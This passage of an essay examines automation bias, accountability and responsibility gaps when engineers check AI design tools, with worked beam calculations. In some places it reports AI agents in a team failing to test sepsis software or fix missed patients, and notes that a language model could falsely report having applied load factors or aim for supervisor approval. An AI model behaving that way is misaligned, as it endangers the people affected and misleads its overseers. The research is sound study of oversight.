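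Research in aviation makes the effect of experience even less clear, because Mosier and colleagues found that more experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors. One possible reason is that "experience" can mean time spent doing the work, such as reading scans or designing floors, or time spent using a reliable machine. The work gives people the skill to recognise a wrong answer, while using the machine gives them a habit of not looking for one. An engineer with twenty years of practice and a month with an AI tool has a lot of the skill and little of the habit, but that balance will change as she keeps using the tool.

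People may also lose the skill of spotting errors. Bengio and colleagues cite a clinical study in which doctors' ability to detect tumours without AI had fallen by about 6% three months after AI assistance was introduced. If something similar happens in design offices, automation bias could lead to a loss of skill, and an engineer who no longer designs beams by hand would be less likely to notice that 90 kN/m was the wrong load.

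### Errors that only a knowledge of the rules reveals

In the largest experiment of this kind, reported in *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 crowdworkers, rather than professionals, to check greenhouse gas figures in tables from company reports. Each table came with a suggested value "according to the AI", though the researchers wrote all the suggestions by hand to control the errors. Participants had to decide whether the value was correct. Each saw ten tables, and the researchers scored the last seven, four of which had wrong suggestions.

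People noticed some types of error far more often than others. They caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, and about 77% of those in which the suggestion was a number from the table but for the wrong year or category of emissions. They caught only 31% of errors in which the suggestion didn't follow one of the definitions in the instructions.

The missing load factors look most like that last type, because only someone who had the rule about strength in mind would see that 90 kN/m was wrong.

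Automation bias may explain some of the 31%, but the experiment had no group that worked without suggestions for comparison. One result suggests that many participants probably just did not understand the rules, which they had learned minutes earlier from a short tutorial. On one table the suggestion was correct, but seeing why required knowledge of how companies account for electricity. Only 21% of participants handled that table correctly. Most rejected the right answer, which they would have accepted if they were simply deferring to the AI. A structural engineer knows the rule about load factors very well, so the 31% is probably too pessimistic for her.

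The experiment also tested whether people correct fewer errors when correcting them takes more effort. Some participants had to type in the right value whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong, while others only had to mark it. Those who had to type made fewer corrections and let more errors through. The International AI Safety Report gives this as one of the main findings, but Beck and colleagues describe it as a "weak tendency". Participants who had to type also changed fewer correct suggestions, and their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others.

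The first three suggestions were all correct for half of the participants and all wrong for the other half, but this made no meaningful difference to how they treated the rest. This does not fit the idea that people trust a program more after it succeeds, although three suggestions may be too few to show the effect, since an engineer forms her opinion of a tool over months. The result does suggest that people arrive with an opinion of AI that a few examples do not change. Some participants had answered a survey about their attitudes to AI a week earlier, and those who liked AI more went on to miss more errors. Attitudes were not randomly assigned, so something else about those people could explain the difference.

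The participants also spent almost as long on wrong suggestions as on correct ones (54 seconds against 55), so nothing seems to have made them slow down when a suggestion was wrong.

### Language models and the missing experiment on engineers

Most of this research used aids that gave a category, a number or an alarm. A language model also gives reasons, in confident and well-organised prose. *Augmentation or erosion?* considers it plausible that fluent text makes automation bias more likely, but reports that none of the studies it identified had tested this directly. Bengio and colleagues think that evidence of automation bias with generative AI has accumulated. They cite a study in which people wrote with a chatbot's help, and both the opinions in their texts and their own opinions moved towards those the model suggested. This shows that a language model can influence judgement, but the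 study cannot show how often people accept a model's errors, because opinions have no correct answer to check against.

In design work, the printed reasoning could make errors easier or harder to catch. The engineer had a fair chance of noticing the error because the tool printed w = 40 + 50. If it had reported only "IPE 330, 81%", she would have had to start from scratch to find it. But a neat page of working, with clause numbers, may also look as if somebody has already checked it. Handing the check to another AI model does not avoid the problem. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) found that models reviewing computer code were also too ready to accept another tool's false assurances.

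Nobody appears to have published an experiment that gave structural engineers or architects a program's wrong design and counted how many accepted it. Researchers could run one without much difficulty by asking a few hundred engineers to size the beams for a small floor, giving half of them a tool's output with the factors missing from some beams, and comparing the errors in the two groups' drawings. Until then, any figure for the percentage of engineers who would accept a wrong design is a guess based on other professions.

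Engineers may do better than the radiologists on a single beam, because an engineer can work out wL²/8 in a minute and get a definite answer, whereas a radiologist has no such calculation for a mammogram. The engineer also usually has days rather than seconds. But a radiologist at least looks at every image, while an engineer with thousands of members may never look at most of them.

### Whether following a good program is a mistake

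Some of what psychologists call bias may be good sense. If a program is nearly always right and checking takes time, a sensible person will leave some of its output unchecked and will sometimes miss an error as a result. The missed error does not prove that she decided badly. A check is worth making when:

p × d × L > c

A check is worth making when p × d × L is greater than c, where p is the chance that the output is wrong, d is the chance that the check would find the error, L is the loss it would prevent, and c is the cost of the check. Suppose that 1% of the beams a tool designs are wrong, a check finds 90% of errors, strengthening a beam after the tenants have moved in costs £20,000, and the check takes ten minutes of an engineer's time, which costs £20. The check is worth 0.01 × 0.9 × £20,000 = £180, so she should make it. If only one beam in 2,000 is wrong, the check is worth £9, and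 on these invented figures she would be right to skip it. The possibility of injury would raise L and strengthen the case for checking.

This argument is strong against studies that simply count missed errors as bias, but weaker against the cockpit experiment. Students there followed false instructions even though they knew that the gauges contradicting them were perfectly accurate. If they had been sensibly saving their attention for the joystick, the students with the aid should have tracked the target better than those without it, and they did not. They also did not think the aid was infallible. In a questionnaire afterwards, they estimated on average that it was right about 82% of the time, below its true figure of 94% on each kind of failure, yet they had followed most of its false instructions.

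The formula also doesn't specify who bears the loss L. The engineer spends her own time on the check, but if the beam is too weak, the loss falls mainly on the tenants or the owner, and she suffers only if somebody finds out. Suppose that one such error in a hundred is discovered and then costs her £20,000. For a purely selfish engineer the check is worth £180 / 100 = £1.80, far less than £20 of her time. Skipping it can therefore be reasonable for her even though it is bad for the tenants. Few engineers are that selfish, but the calculation shows why it is not enough to answer that people rely on programs rationally. The students may have felt something similar, since those who agreed that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" made more errors of both kinds.

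### Whether the laboratory results apply at work

Critics reasonably question who takes part in these studies. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited people from Amazon's crowdworking site, who had no stake in the task and good reason to hurry. Others used experts, such as medical students, on work that was not part of their job. The evidence of bias was much weaker when experts did a task from their own field, as they did in all four studies that found no bias. The survey suggests that many participants had no incentive to review the AI's recommendations properly.

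That is probably part of the explanation, but it can't be all of it. The pilots and Dratsch's radiologists were professionals doing something close to their normal work, and the effects were still large. In Beck and colleagues' study, a bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants did not improve accuracy, but the bonus was only 75 pence, a much weaker incentive than having a career at stake.

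The programs in the experiments were also wrong more often than a good design tool is likely to be. The aid failed on 12 events in 100 in the cockpit experiment, and the suggestions were wrong in 12 of 40 later mammograms and in four of the seven scored emissions tables. Experimenters need frequent errors, because otherwise they would have to test people for weeks. A good design tool may get one beam in several hundred wrong. If Parasuraman and Manzey are right, such rare errors should be harder to catch, because an engineer who has seen hundreds of correct results will have learned to think that checking is pointless, so the problem may be worse in practice than in the experiments.

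So the percentages should not be applied outside the laboratory. It still seems likely that trained people in a design office can miss errors they have the knowledge to find, and that skill reduces this risk without reliably removing it. This weakens premise P4 but does not refute it. P4 is more believable when a competent engineer carefully checks a few important members than when the same engineer scrolls through a thousand results at the end of the week.

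### Ignoring good advice

People also make the opposite mistake of rejecting a program's advice because it comes from a program. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by radiology societies from several countries, warns of this "algorithmic aversion" alongside automation bias. According to research that Beck and colleagues review, people turn against an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it outperforms humans overall. Similarly, the paper-mill operators in Lee and See's review rejected controllers that would have helped them.

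Suspicion can lead people to change correct answers even when it helps them catch errors. In the emissions experiment, the participants who liked AI least caught more errors, but they also changed more suggestions that had been right. They still did better overall than the other participants, in a test where more than half of the scored suggestions were wrong. If a program is nearly always right, suspicious users have few errors to catch and many more chances to change a correct answer, so they could easily do worse than the others.

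In design, needless suspicion of a tool usually wastes money but doesn't reduce safety. Suppose the supplier fixes the tool, and it now correctly selects an IPE 360 beam at 92% of its capacity. The engineer remembers the earlier error and specifies a larger IPE 400 to be safe. The client then pays for about 37 kg of extra steel in one beam, or about 11 tonnes in 300.

Rejecting a correct warning is far more dangerous. FIGG may have done this when it set aside the higher of its figures for the joint in the Miami footbridge, but nobody can say whether it distrusted the model that produced them or trusted the two models it used too much.

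## What makes checking a program's work more effective

If an accountable engineer checks a program's output no more carefully than someone with nothing to lose, her accountability does little to make a new building safer. Checking also matters for P4, because an engineer who could find an error but never looks has not made the output her own. Studies of whether accountability makes people check better have had mixed results. The order in which people do the work, and what the program reports about it, may matter at least as much.

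### Whether accountable people check more carefully

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published a direct test in 2000, using another flight simulation. Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, report that participants showed less automation bias when they were responsible for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. In both cases they were accountable for getting things right. An engineer whose firm mainly holds her accountable for meeting a deadline has a reason to check less.

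Airline pilots responded differently when Mosier, Skitka and colleagues imposed accountability on them in a simulator. It had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable for their work and for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. But the researchers noticed this pattern only afterwards, and careful pilots may simply be more likely to say that they feel accountable. Pilots can also already lose their licences, so an experimenter can't add much accountability. The same is true of engineers, so the result doesn't tell us what would happen if a country abolished engineers' accountability.

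Kupfer and colleagues ran an experiment in which 93 people, most of them students, used an AI dashboard to pick the best five of ten applicants for each of two jobs. The researchers built three errors into each set of scores. Two applicants scored too high although they lacked an essential qualification, and one scored too low because the program had not recognised a degree title. Participants could find these errors only by opening the pages behind the scores.

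One group read that they were responsible for the decision under European data protection law and would have to explain it afterwards. They reported feeling more responsible than the other participants, but did not check significantly more than a control group that had read only basic instructions. Another group read how the AI produced its scores and that similar systems had made errors. In the first task, they opened an average of about 15 of the most detailed pages, compared with 8 in the control group, but most other measures of checking showed no significant difference. Neither group chose better applicants than the control group, which had little room to improve because it was already picking more than four of the best five.

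People who feel responsible for a program's errors have a reason to check its work, but they may not know where the errors are likely to be. An engineer who knows that her tool sometimes omits load factors will check for them in the first line of the calculation. Kupfer and colleagues also describe earlier experiments in which people who had seen a program fail during training relied on it less afterwards. In a flight simulation, participants who learned about automation bias and were encouraged to verify the system did better than those who were only prompted to verify it. A design firm could apply both findings by giving its engineers practice calculations that contain known errors.

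### Answering for the method or for the result

People can be accountable for how they reached a decision (process accountability) or for how it turned out (outcome accountability). *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews research on when accountability reduces bias, has no effect or makes bias worse. Process accountability gives better results in most laboratory studies. According to *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014), people who expect to explain their method search for information more thoroughly and judge probabilities better. One proposed reason is that outcome accountability puts people under stress by demanding accurate answers, but gives them no guidance on how to find them.

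One researcher told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement. To become more self-critical, people need to answer to an audience they respect and whose views they don't know, without feeling pressure to justify what they have already said or done. Psych Safety's *Accountability*, a summary of Tetlock's early work, adds that people must know they will be accountable before they see the evidence. An engineer who first hears of an audit after signing has more reason to defend her calculation than to look for mistakes in it.

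Engineers rarely meet the condition that the evaluator's views be unknown. Patil and colleagues point out that participants in most experiments didn't know which procedures their evaluators considered good, so they had to think of a defence that would satisfy anyone. In an organisation, people usually know which procedure their managers approve of, and they may follow it to look careful even when it is inadequate. The written decision that RICS requires of surveyors could have this problem, since a surveyor can learn what a satisfactory form looks like. It would be harder to prepare for a colleague who picks one calculation at random and asks why the load is 90 kN/m.

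Outcome accountability did better in a much longer experiment. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017, *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*) randomly assigned more than a thousand people to different kinds of accountability, or to none, in a ten-month contest to forecast world events. Accountable forecasters were more accurate than the others, and those who answered for their results were more accurate than those who answered for their reasoning. That gap grew over time. But forecasters who answered for their reasoning shared what they knew more effectively, and people who read their explanations made better forecasts.

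This is the best evidence here that accountability can improve judgement over months of work. But the forecasters found out whether they had been right, and the engineer with the under-designed beam probably never will, because the beam will stand for decades even without its load factors. For outcome accountability to work in structural design, somebody has to supply that feedback, for example by recalculating a few of her beams each month and showing her the results. If she also has to explain her method, her colleagues can learn from it, as the readers did in the forecasting contest.

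### Real choices and clear duties

Accountability may have less effect if the program leaves a person almost nothing to decide. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, asked 274 people to watch ten short videos from a delivery drone. Each time the drone got into difficulty, participants had a few seconds to choose what it should do. A simulated AI greyed out actions it classed as unsafe, so some participants could choose from all six actions and others from four, two or only one. On the last flight every action led to a crash, and participants then rated how responsible they were.

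Participants who were left one option by the AI felt less responsible than those with two, four or six, who did not differ significantly from one another. The drone also crashed less often only when the AI left one option, so the only design that improved safety also weakened people's sense of responsibility. Participants could reject every option but did so in fewer than 2% of decisions. It is less clear whether people with one option held the AI more responsible. The abstract reports no change in how participants rated the AI's responsibility, but the results section reports a difference between the groups with one option and six. The study did not test whether people who feel less responsible check less.

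A beam tool that displays "IPE 330" above an approve button is close to the single-option design. Offering the engineer three beam sizes would not give her a useful choice, because the tool would compare all three with the same wrong moment of 180 kNm. Asking her to confirm or change the loads would be better, because that is where the error is.

Responsibility can also weaken when several workers share a job, even if the workers are programs. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own, to write hospital software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents had instructions to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but the data made it impossible to do both. In some trials one agent did the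 whole job, and in others a manager agent divided it among eight others running on the same model.

With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower when a team wrote the software than when a single agent did. For two of the other models, the gap was about five points or less. Team members were less likely than single agents to test the finished software on real data, to notice that it was missing patients, and to fix it when they did notice. These differences accounted for about 84% of the gap between single agents and teams.

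The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, a single agent that had to make sure the whole system was safe and could change any part of it. The safety lead alone worked well with three of the five models. Telling every agent that it was personally responsible for safety did not reliably close the gap, and neither did having agents review each other's work, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems.

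Fear of a penalty cannot explain the lead's success, because an AI agent has no licence to lose. The lead seems to have needed only a clear duty and the power to act on it, which is role responsibility rather than accountability. The same may be true of engineers, so some of the benefit that people attribute to the threat of discipline may come from knowing that a task is theirs. However, the experiment covered only Anthropic's models. On a second task, recommending news articles, the gaps were smaller and shared responsibility explained them less well.

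The safety lead's duty was also more specific than an engineer of record's. The lead had to make sure that the combined system worked, whereas an engineer can seal a set of drawings after checking each one separately. For a building designed with AI, the equivalent duty would be to check that the architect's deck, the loads, the brackets and the drawings are all consistent.

### Deciding before seeing the output

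An engineer can catch a tool's error more easily if she works out her own answer before reading the tool's, because she then only has to notice that the two answers differ, rather than notice that something is wrong with the tool's answer by itself. Psychologists call arrangements that make people think before accepting advice "cognitive forcing functions".

Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested ways to get people to check an AI's suggestions in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They recruited 199 people online, showed them pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI made suggestions and identified the right ingredient to replace 75% of the time. Otherwise, it suggested replacing the ingredient with the next most carbohydrates. Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation at once. Others had to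 make their own choice first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it. Another group had no help from the AI.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI to the wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |

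The forcing designs helped people resist wrong advice without losing the benefit of good advice. They fell far short of removing the problem, since people with no AI still did much better on the meals the AI got wrong. The researchers pooled the three designs and found no significant difference between them, so the results don't show whether deciding first works better than, for example, a 30-second delay.

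Participants who trusted the AI more did worse when it was wrong, as did those who said they would like to use it often. This creates a conflict for software companies, which have good commercial reasons to build the version that customers enjoy. A design firm has more reason to accept some inconvenience because it is responsible for the drawings.

One popular proposal is to let the AI handle the questions it is confident about and pass the rest to people. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 such low-confidence questions, of which the AI had answered 76 wrongly. Showing people the AI's leading answers raised their accuracy by about 17 percentage points where the AI was right. Where the AI was wrong, their accuracy did not improve significantly, and they adopted its wrong answers more than half the time. These questions did need a person, but seeing the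 AI's answers made people less useful. An engineer given a beam that a tool has marked as doubtful should therefore probably size it herself before looking at the tool's choice.

### An independent hand calculation

For the steel beam, deciding first takes about a minute. The engineer reads the loads from the drawings, 40 and 50 kN/m. The safety factors are 1.35 and 1.5, so 1.4 is a good enough average for an estimate:

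w ≈ 1.4 × (40 + 50) = 126 kN/m

M ≈ 126 × 4² / 8 = 252 kNm

The exact answer is 258 kNm, so her estimate is about 2% low. When she opens the tool's output, she finds 180 kNm, nearly 30% below her estimate. Rounding cannot explain that gap, so she has to find out which figure is wrong. She did not need to suspect the load factors to notice the problem, and the same estimate would have exposed a wrong span or a misplaced decimal point.

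The calculation has to be independent, though. Suppose she takes the load from the tool's output to save time:

M = 90 × 4² / 8 = 180 kNm

The two figures now agree. She has confirmed the arithmetic, which was already correct, and is probably more confident in the beam, which is still under-designed.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose the tool gets 1% of beams wrong, 60% of those errors are in the loads, and the engineer's check catches 95% of the errors that it is able to reveal. If she starts from the drawings, the share of beams with an undetected error is:

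0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005, or one beam in 2,000

If she starts from the tool's loads, every error in the loads gets past her:

0.01 × (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.05) = 0.0062, or about one beam in 160

Her effort is nearly the same in both cases, but more than twelve times as many errors survive in the second.

At one minute each, estimates for 300 beams would take five hours, compared with 50 hours for full checks. One sum can also test a whole floor. Take an office floor of 600 m² with a permanent load of 5 kN/m² and a variable load of 3 kN/m². With the safety factors, the total is:

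(1.35 × 5 + 1.5 × 3) × 600 = 6,750 kN

The columns and walls support the whole load on the floor, so the forces the tool reports there should add up to the same figure. Without the factors, they would add up to only 4,800 kN. Adding them up would therefore show if the tool had omitted the factors from every beam. It would not show that one beam was undersized, because the loads on the floor would still be right.

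For an irregular structure, a competent engineer's estimate may be 20% or 30% out, so it can reveal only large errors. An engineer in a hurry could also forget the factors herself. A calculation from out-of-date drawings will match the output of a tool that used the same drawings, even if the architect has since changed the deck to stone. For complicated members, a second analysis in different software is better, provided that someone compares the results. FIGG had several models of the Miami footbridge and still designed the joint from the lower figures.

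### Explanations that a person can test

A program's explanations often fail to help people check its work. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026) describes a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. Kim and colleagues found the same with language models in 2025. In the 2025 experiment, people got better at telling right answers from wrong ones when they had a source to check or could see an inconsistency in the explanation. Chen and colleagues found in 2023 that examples helped people, but displays of how much each factor contributed to the answer did not.

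An explanation seems to make checking more effective when it contains something the reader can test. An engineer who reads "IPE 330, because the moment of 180 kNm is below its resistance of 221 kNm" can compare both numbers with her own, whereas "IPE 330 provides an efficient and code-compliant solution" only encourages her to agree.

Lumbroso proposes that every important choice an AI makes should come with the condition under which it would have chosen differently. The beam tool could report that it would have selected a larger section if the moment had exceeded 221 kNm. An engineer who has estimated 252 kNm would see at once that either she or the tool must be wrong. The reported condition might be false, but she could discover that by changing the load and running the tool again. The proposal is plausible but largely untested. Lumbroso supports it mainly with examples from his own software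 projects and acknowledges that they are not controlled evidence.

People sometimes use AI advice well. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), reviewers used an AI assistant to decide whether court cases met the legal requirements for a default judgment, a ruling against someone who has not responded to a lawsuit. They followed some of the assistant's wrong recommendations but caught most of them, and its correct recommendations improved their accuracy more than its mistakes reduced it. The assistant alone did better on every requirement than people working without it, so barring reviewers from using it would have led to more errors.

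The assistant made a separate recommendation for each requirement, which may have made its mistakes easier to find. A beam tool could similarly ask the engineer to confirm the span, loads, factors and strength one by one. But the study did not compare separate recommendations with a single overall verdict, and an engineer could still confirm all four items without thinking about them.

### Keeping the skill to check

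All of this depends on engineers who can still design a beam themselves. The best-known evidence that people lose such skills is the clinical study of colonoscopy (examination of the bowel with a camera) that Bengio and colleagues cite. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to help doctors spot adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. They looked only at examinations done without the AI, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones, a fall of about a fifth.

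The study was observational, so differences in the patients or the doctors' workload could explain part of the fall. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill that takes years to learn. The doctors may instead have got used to the AI directing their attention, in which case they might recover quickly without it. The distinction matters less for an engineer, because either change would make her more likely to miss the wrong load.

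Junior engineers may never acquire the skill in the first place. An engineer learns to recognize that 90 kN/m is the wrong load by designing dozens of beams and having a senior engineer correct the work. This is also the work that firms can most easily give to a program. A firm could save money this way for ten years and then find that few of its engineers can check the program's designs. The Institution of Structural Engineers already advises keeping such tools from the most junior engineers until they understand the process themselves. But an individual firm has little reason to pay for that training if its trainees can leave for a competitor once they are competent.

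Deciding first could also help here, because a junior engineer who sizes a beam before seeing the tool's answer gets both practice and feedback. Doing this in full for 15 of a building's 300 beams, at ten minutes each, would take her two and a half hours. A senior engineer would still have to look at the disagreements, since the junior might abandon a correct answer after seeing a different one from the tool.

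Checking also has to be work that people can bear to do. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed conversations between students and an AI learning assistant. The tutors found the task repetitive and could not tell whether their corrections changed anything. A filter that let them choose which conversations to review made the work more stimulating, but changes to the screen did not resolve their doubts about whether the work mattered. Eight tutors are too few to establish much, but an engineer who reports the missing factors and never hears what the supplier did about them would probably react the same way.

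### What the program should report

Even a skilled engineer can check only what she can see. Several professional bodies already ask for records of the data, methods and assumptions behind AI-assisted work. For the beam, a useful record from the tool would include:

- the loads it used, the factors it applied to them, and its assumption that the floor restrains the beam's upper edge
- the drawing and revision that each load came from, and the code clause behind each factor
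- any input it was unsure of, such as a load that it had to read from a poor scan
- anything it did not do, such as checking the connections or opening a file that was missing.

The first item would have exposed the error, but only if the record came from the calculation itself. A language model that writes its report separately could easily write that it had applied the factors even if it had not, because reports on such calculations usually include that statement. The safest record is one that conventional software fills in with the actual numbers. Confidence scores would have been less useful, since the tool gave no sign of uncertainty when it left out the factors.

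The last item is the hardest for an engineer to check, because a finished calculation looks the same whether or not the program found every file. If the client's schedule of storage loads is missing and the program assumes an ordinary office load, the engineer may check every line without learning that the schedule existed. OpenAI also found that extra instructions in its coding agent substantially reduced these omissions. A design firm could instruct its tool to list every document it looked for and could not open, and an engineer could compare that list with the project's document register.

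A program's assessment of its own work is a poor substitute for such a record. Language models tend to favour their own output, so a firm that asks a model to assess a beam the model designed should expect a favourable answer. Lumbroso warns that an AI agent whose only measure of success is approval will check its work against what its supervisor is likely to accept rather than against the task.

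AI companies' rules support some of this. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks them to be honest about what they did and did not do and how confident they are, as a conscientious professional would be. OpenAI's usage policies, as revised in October 2025, forbid using its services to give tailored advice that requires a licence unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. The policies give law and medicine as examples, but the structural design of a particular building would seem to qualify wherever the law reserves that work for licensed engineers. They do not define "appropriately", so an engineer who only glanced at a summary of the design could claim to comply. Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 is more specific and requires a qualified professional to review the output before anyone relies on it. That requirement applies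 only to listed consumer uses, which include legal, medical and financial advice but not engineering.

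## Whether AI leaves harm that nobody is responsible for

Some philosophers think that AI can cause harm for which someone should be responsible, even though no person meets the conditions for responsibility. They call this a responsibility gap. If building design has such gaps, P5 is false for the errors that fall into them, and the seal on the drawing identifies someone who does not deserve the blame.

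### The argument from learning machines

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) started the debate. Matthias argued that the manual for an ordinary machine describes what it will do, so users can control the machine and are responsible for the results. If the machine does something the manual doesn't cover, the manufacturer is responsible instead. A man who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the candle maker is. Sometimes nobody is responsible. If a NASA technician loses a remote-controlled vehicle in a sandstorm on Mars, where his signals take 20 minutes to arrive, society bears the loss.

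Matthias thought learning machines upset this arrangement. He imagined lifts in an office tower that adapt to the building's traffic. One day they leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lifts had changed their own settings since leaving the factory. They learn by trial and error, so occasional mistakes are part of how they work rather than a defect.

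The argument has four premises, although Matthias largely takes the last two for granted:

- M1: A person is responsible for an outcome only if they had enough knowledge of it and control over it.
- M2: For some outcomes of learning machines, neither the makers nor the users have that knowledge and control.
- M3: The machine is not a moral agent, so it cannot be responsible either.
- M4: Some of these outcomes call for somebody to be responsible.

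Together they imply that for some harm, someone should be responsible but nobody is. Matthias did not think people would give up learning machines, so he concluded that morality and the law would have to change.

Most design tools do not learn on the job as the lifts do, since a language model usually stays the same until its supplier updates it. But M2 does not depend on learning on the job. Matthias also pointed out that nobody can read what a neural network has learned, so its makers can only give it test cases and watch what it does. This is true of language models too.

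The engineer makes a bigger difference. In a footnote, Matthias dismissed the obvious solution of having a human expert verify every output and take responsibility for it. His example was a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places without a pathologist. If every machine could have an expert, he wrote, "nobody would need the machine in the first place." That is not true of structural design, where firms already employ experts and buy tools to save them time. He made a better point in his conclusion, that supervision can be impossible for economic reasons. A firm with 300 beams to check and no budget for 50 hours of checking is close to that situation.

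In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) applied similar reasoning to war. He imagined an aircraft controlled by an advanced AI that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. The programmers could not predict what the AI would choose once it had learned from experience, and Sparrow compared blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. Punishing the commanding officer would mean punishing him for a decision he did not make. Punishing the machine would make no sense unless it could suffer. Sparrow believed that a just war requires someone to answer for the deaths it causes, so he concluded that using such weapons would be wrong.

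A beam tool is less independent than this aircraft. It selects a steel section but has no aims that could compete with the engineer's. It is more like long-range artillery, and Sparrow accepts that an officer who fires a shell is responsible for where it lands, because he took that risk when he fired. Another of Sparrow's examples, in which a person must approve each attack, is closer to engineering. He thought this requirement would avoid the problem for a while, but that the problem would return if the person had to rely on an AI to identify the target. An engineer who signs a design based on figures she cannot check is in a similar position to the person approving the attack, although she has days rather than seconds to decide.

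### Many hands

People had trouble assigning responsibility long before machines could learn. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) points to the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to an outcome that none of them seems responsible enough for it. The political theorist Dennis Thompson described this problem in 1980, and the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum later applied it to computing.

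The balcony could have collapsed this way. The architect shows the stone deck on a revised drawing. The project's coordinator uploads the drawing but forgets to send out the usual notice. The engineer skims the list of new files and misses it. The contractor wonders about the stone's weight but assumes somebody has checked it. Each slip is minor, and none seems proportionate to a collapsed balcony and a broken leg.

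Everyone in this story knew part of the truth or could easily have found it out. The remedy is to make one person responsible for checking that the deck and the brackets match. That would not close the responsibility gap Matthias described, which can arise with one engineer and one program if the engineer could not have known the program was wrong.

AI can add participants to a piece of work and also make the result harder to understand. The company that sells a beam tool may have built it on another company's language model, and an engineer may use it with settings that a colleague chose. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that large organisations already produced gaps in blame without machine learning, and that AI makes these gaps worse for both reasons.

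Kiener (2025) concludes nearly the opposite, that AI leads to an abundance of responsibility because many people are responsible for the same harm. This seems right about the balcony, where four people fell short and the contractor's silence does not excuse the engineer's skimming. The view is less clearly helpful when everyone involved took proper care.

### Five things that can be missing

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci divide the responsibility gap into four gaps because "responsibility" has several meanings. The legal philosopher John Danaher describes a fifth, the retribution gap, in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016).

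| Gap | What is missing | Example from building |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone whom it is fair to blame | A floor fails because of an error that neither the engineer nor the supplier could have found |
| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain a decision to the people it affects | The architect asks why the tool moved a column, and the engineer cannot tell her |
| Public accountability | A public body that can explain its decisions to citizens | A council uses a private company's program to choose which sites to inspect, and cannot say why it skipped one that collapsed |
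| Active responsibility | People who recognise their duty to prevent harm and are able and willing to fulfil it | The supplier's developers think safety is the engineer's job, and she thinks they have tested the tool |
| Retribution | Someone who deserves the punishment that people want to see | A collapse kills several people, and the public demands prison for designers who took every reasonable care |

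Matthias's argument concerns only culpability. The other gaps can exist even when it is clear who is to blame. The engineer who signed the under-designed beam was at fault, but she may still be unable to explain why the tool left out the load factors. Some of these other gaps are also easier to close. A firm can refuse to buy a tool that does not show its loads, and a council can include a right to explanations in its contract. The gap in active responsibility may be the most dangerous of the five because it exists before anyone is hurt and makes harm more likely.

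Danaher describes a gap that arises when people want to punish someone for a harm but nobody deserves punishment. He distinguishes it from a gap in compensation, which insurance or liability without fault can fill. On the view he examines, punishment is right only for people who deserve it. He cites research suggesting that people everywhere punish those who break their group's rules, sometimes to their own disadvantage, and that they match the punishment to how blameworthy the offender was. He argues that as machines cause more harm, people will look for someone to punish, but the machines cannot deserve it, and their makers will often have neither intended the harm nor been reckless about it.

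Danaher argues that people deserve retributive blame only for harm they cause intentionally, recklessly or through gross negligence, not through ordinary negligence. By that standard, building design can have a retribution gap even without AI. An engineer who forgot the load factors in a hand calculation would be careless, but probably not grossly negligent. If her floor collapsed and killed someone, many people might still want her imprisoned.

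A believer in deserved punishment could reply that there is no moral problem, since nobody who deserves punishment escapes it. Danaher accepts this but worries that the public will find a scapegoat. On a building project, this could be the engineer whose name is on the drawings, who would then become what Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone. People might also blame the machine. Danaher describes a study by Kim and Hinds in which people blamed a delivery robot more when it acted more independently and less when it explained its actions. He warns that a manufacturer could exploit this tendency by designing machines that attract blame the manufacturer deserves.

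### Which premise the critics reject

The claim that the machine cannot be responsible (M3) has the fewest critics. According to *Do GenAI avatars open new responsibility gaps?*, Christian List suggests that an AI system might be responsible in its own right, as an organisation can be. But a program, unlike an organisation, has nothing it could lose by being held responsible.

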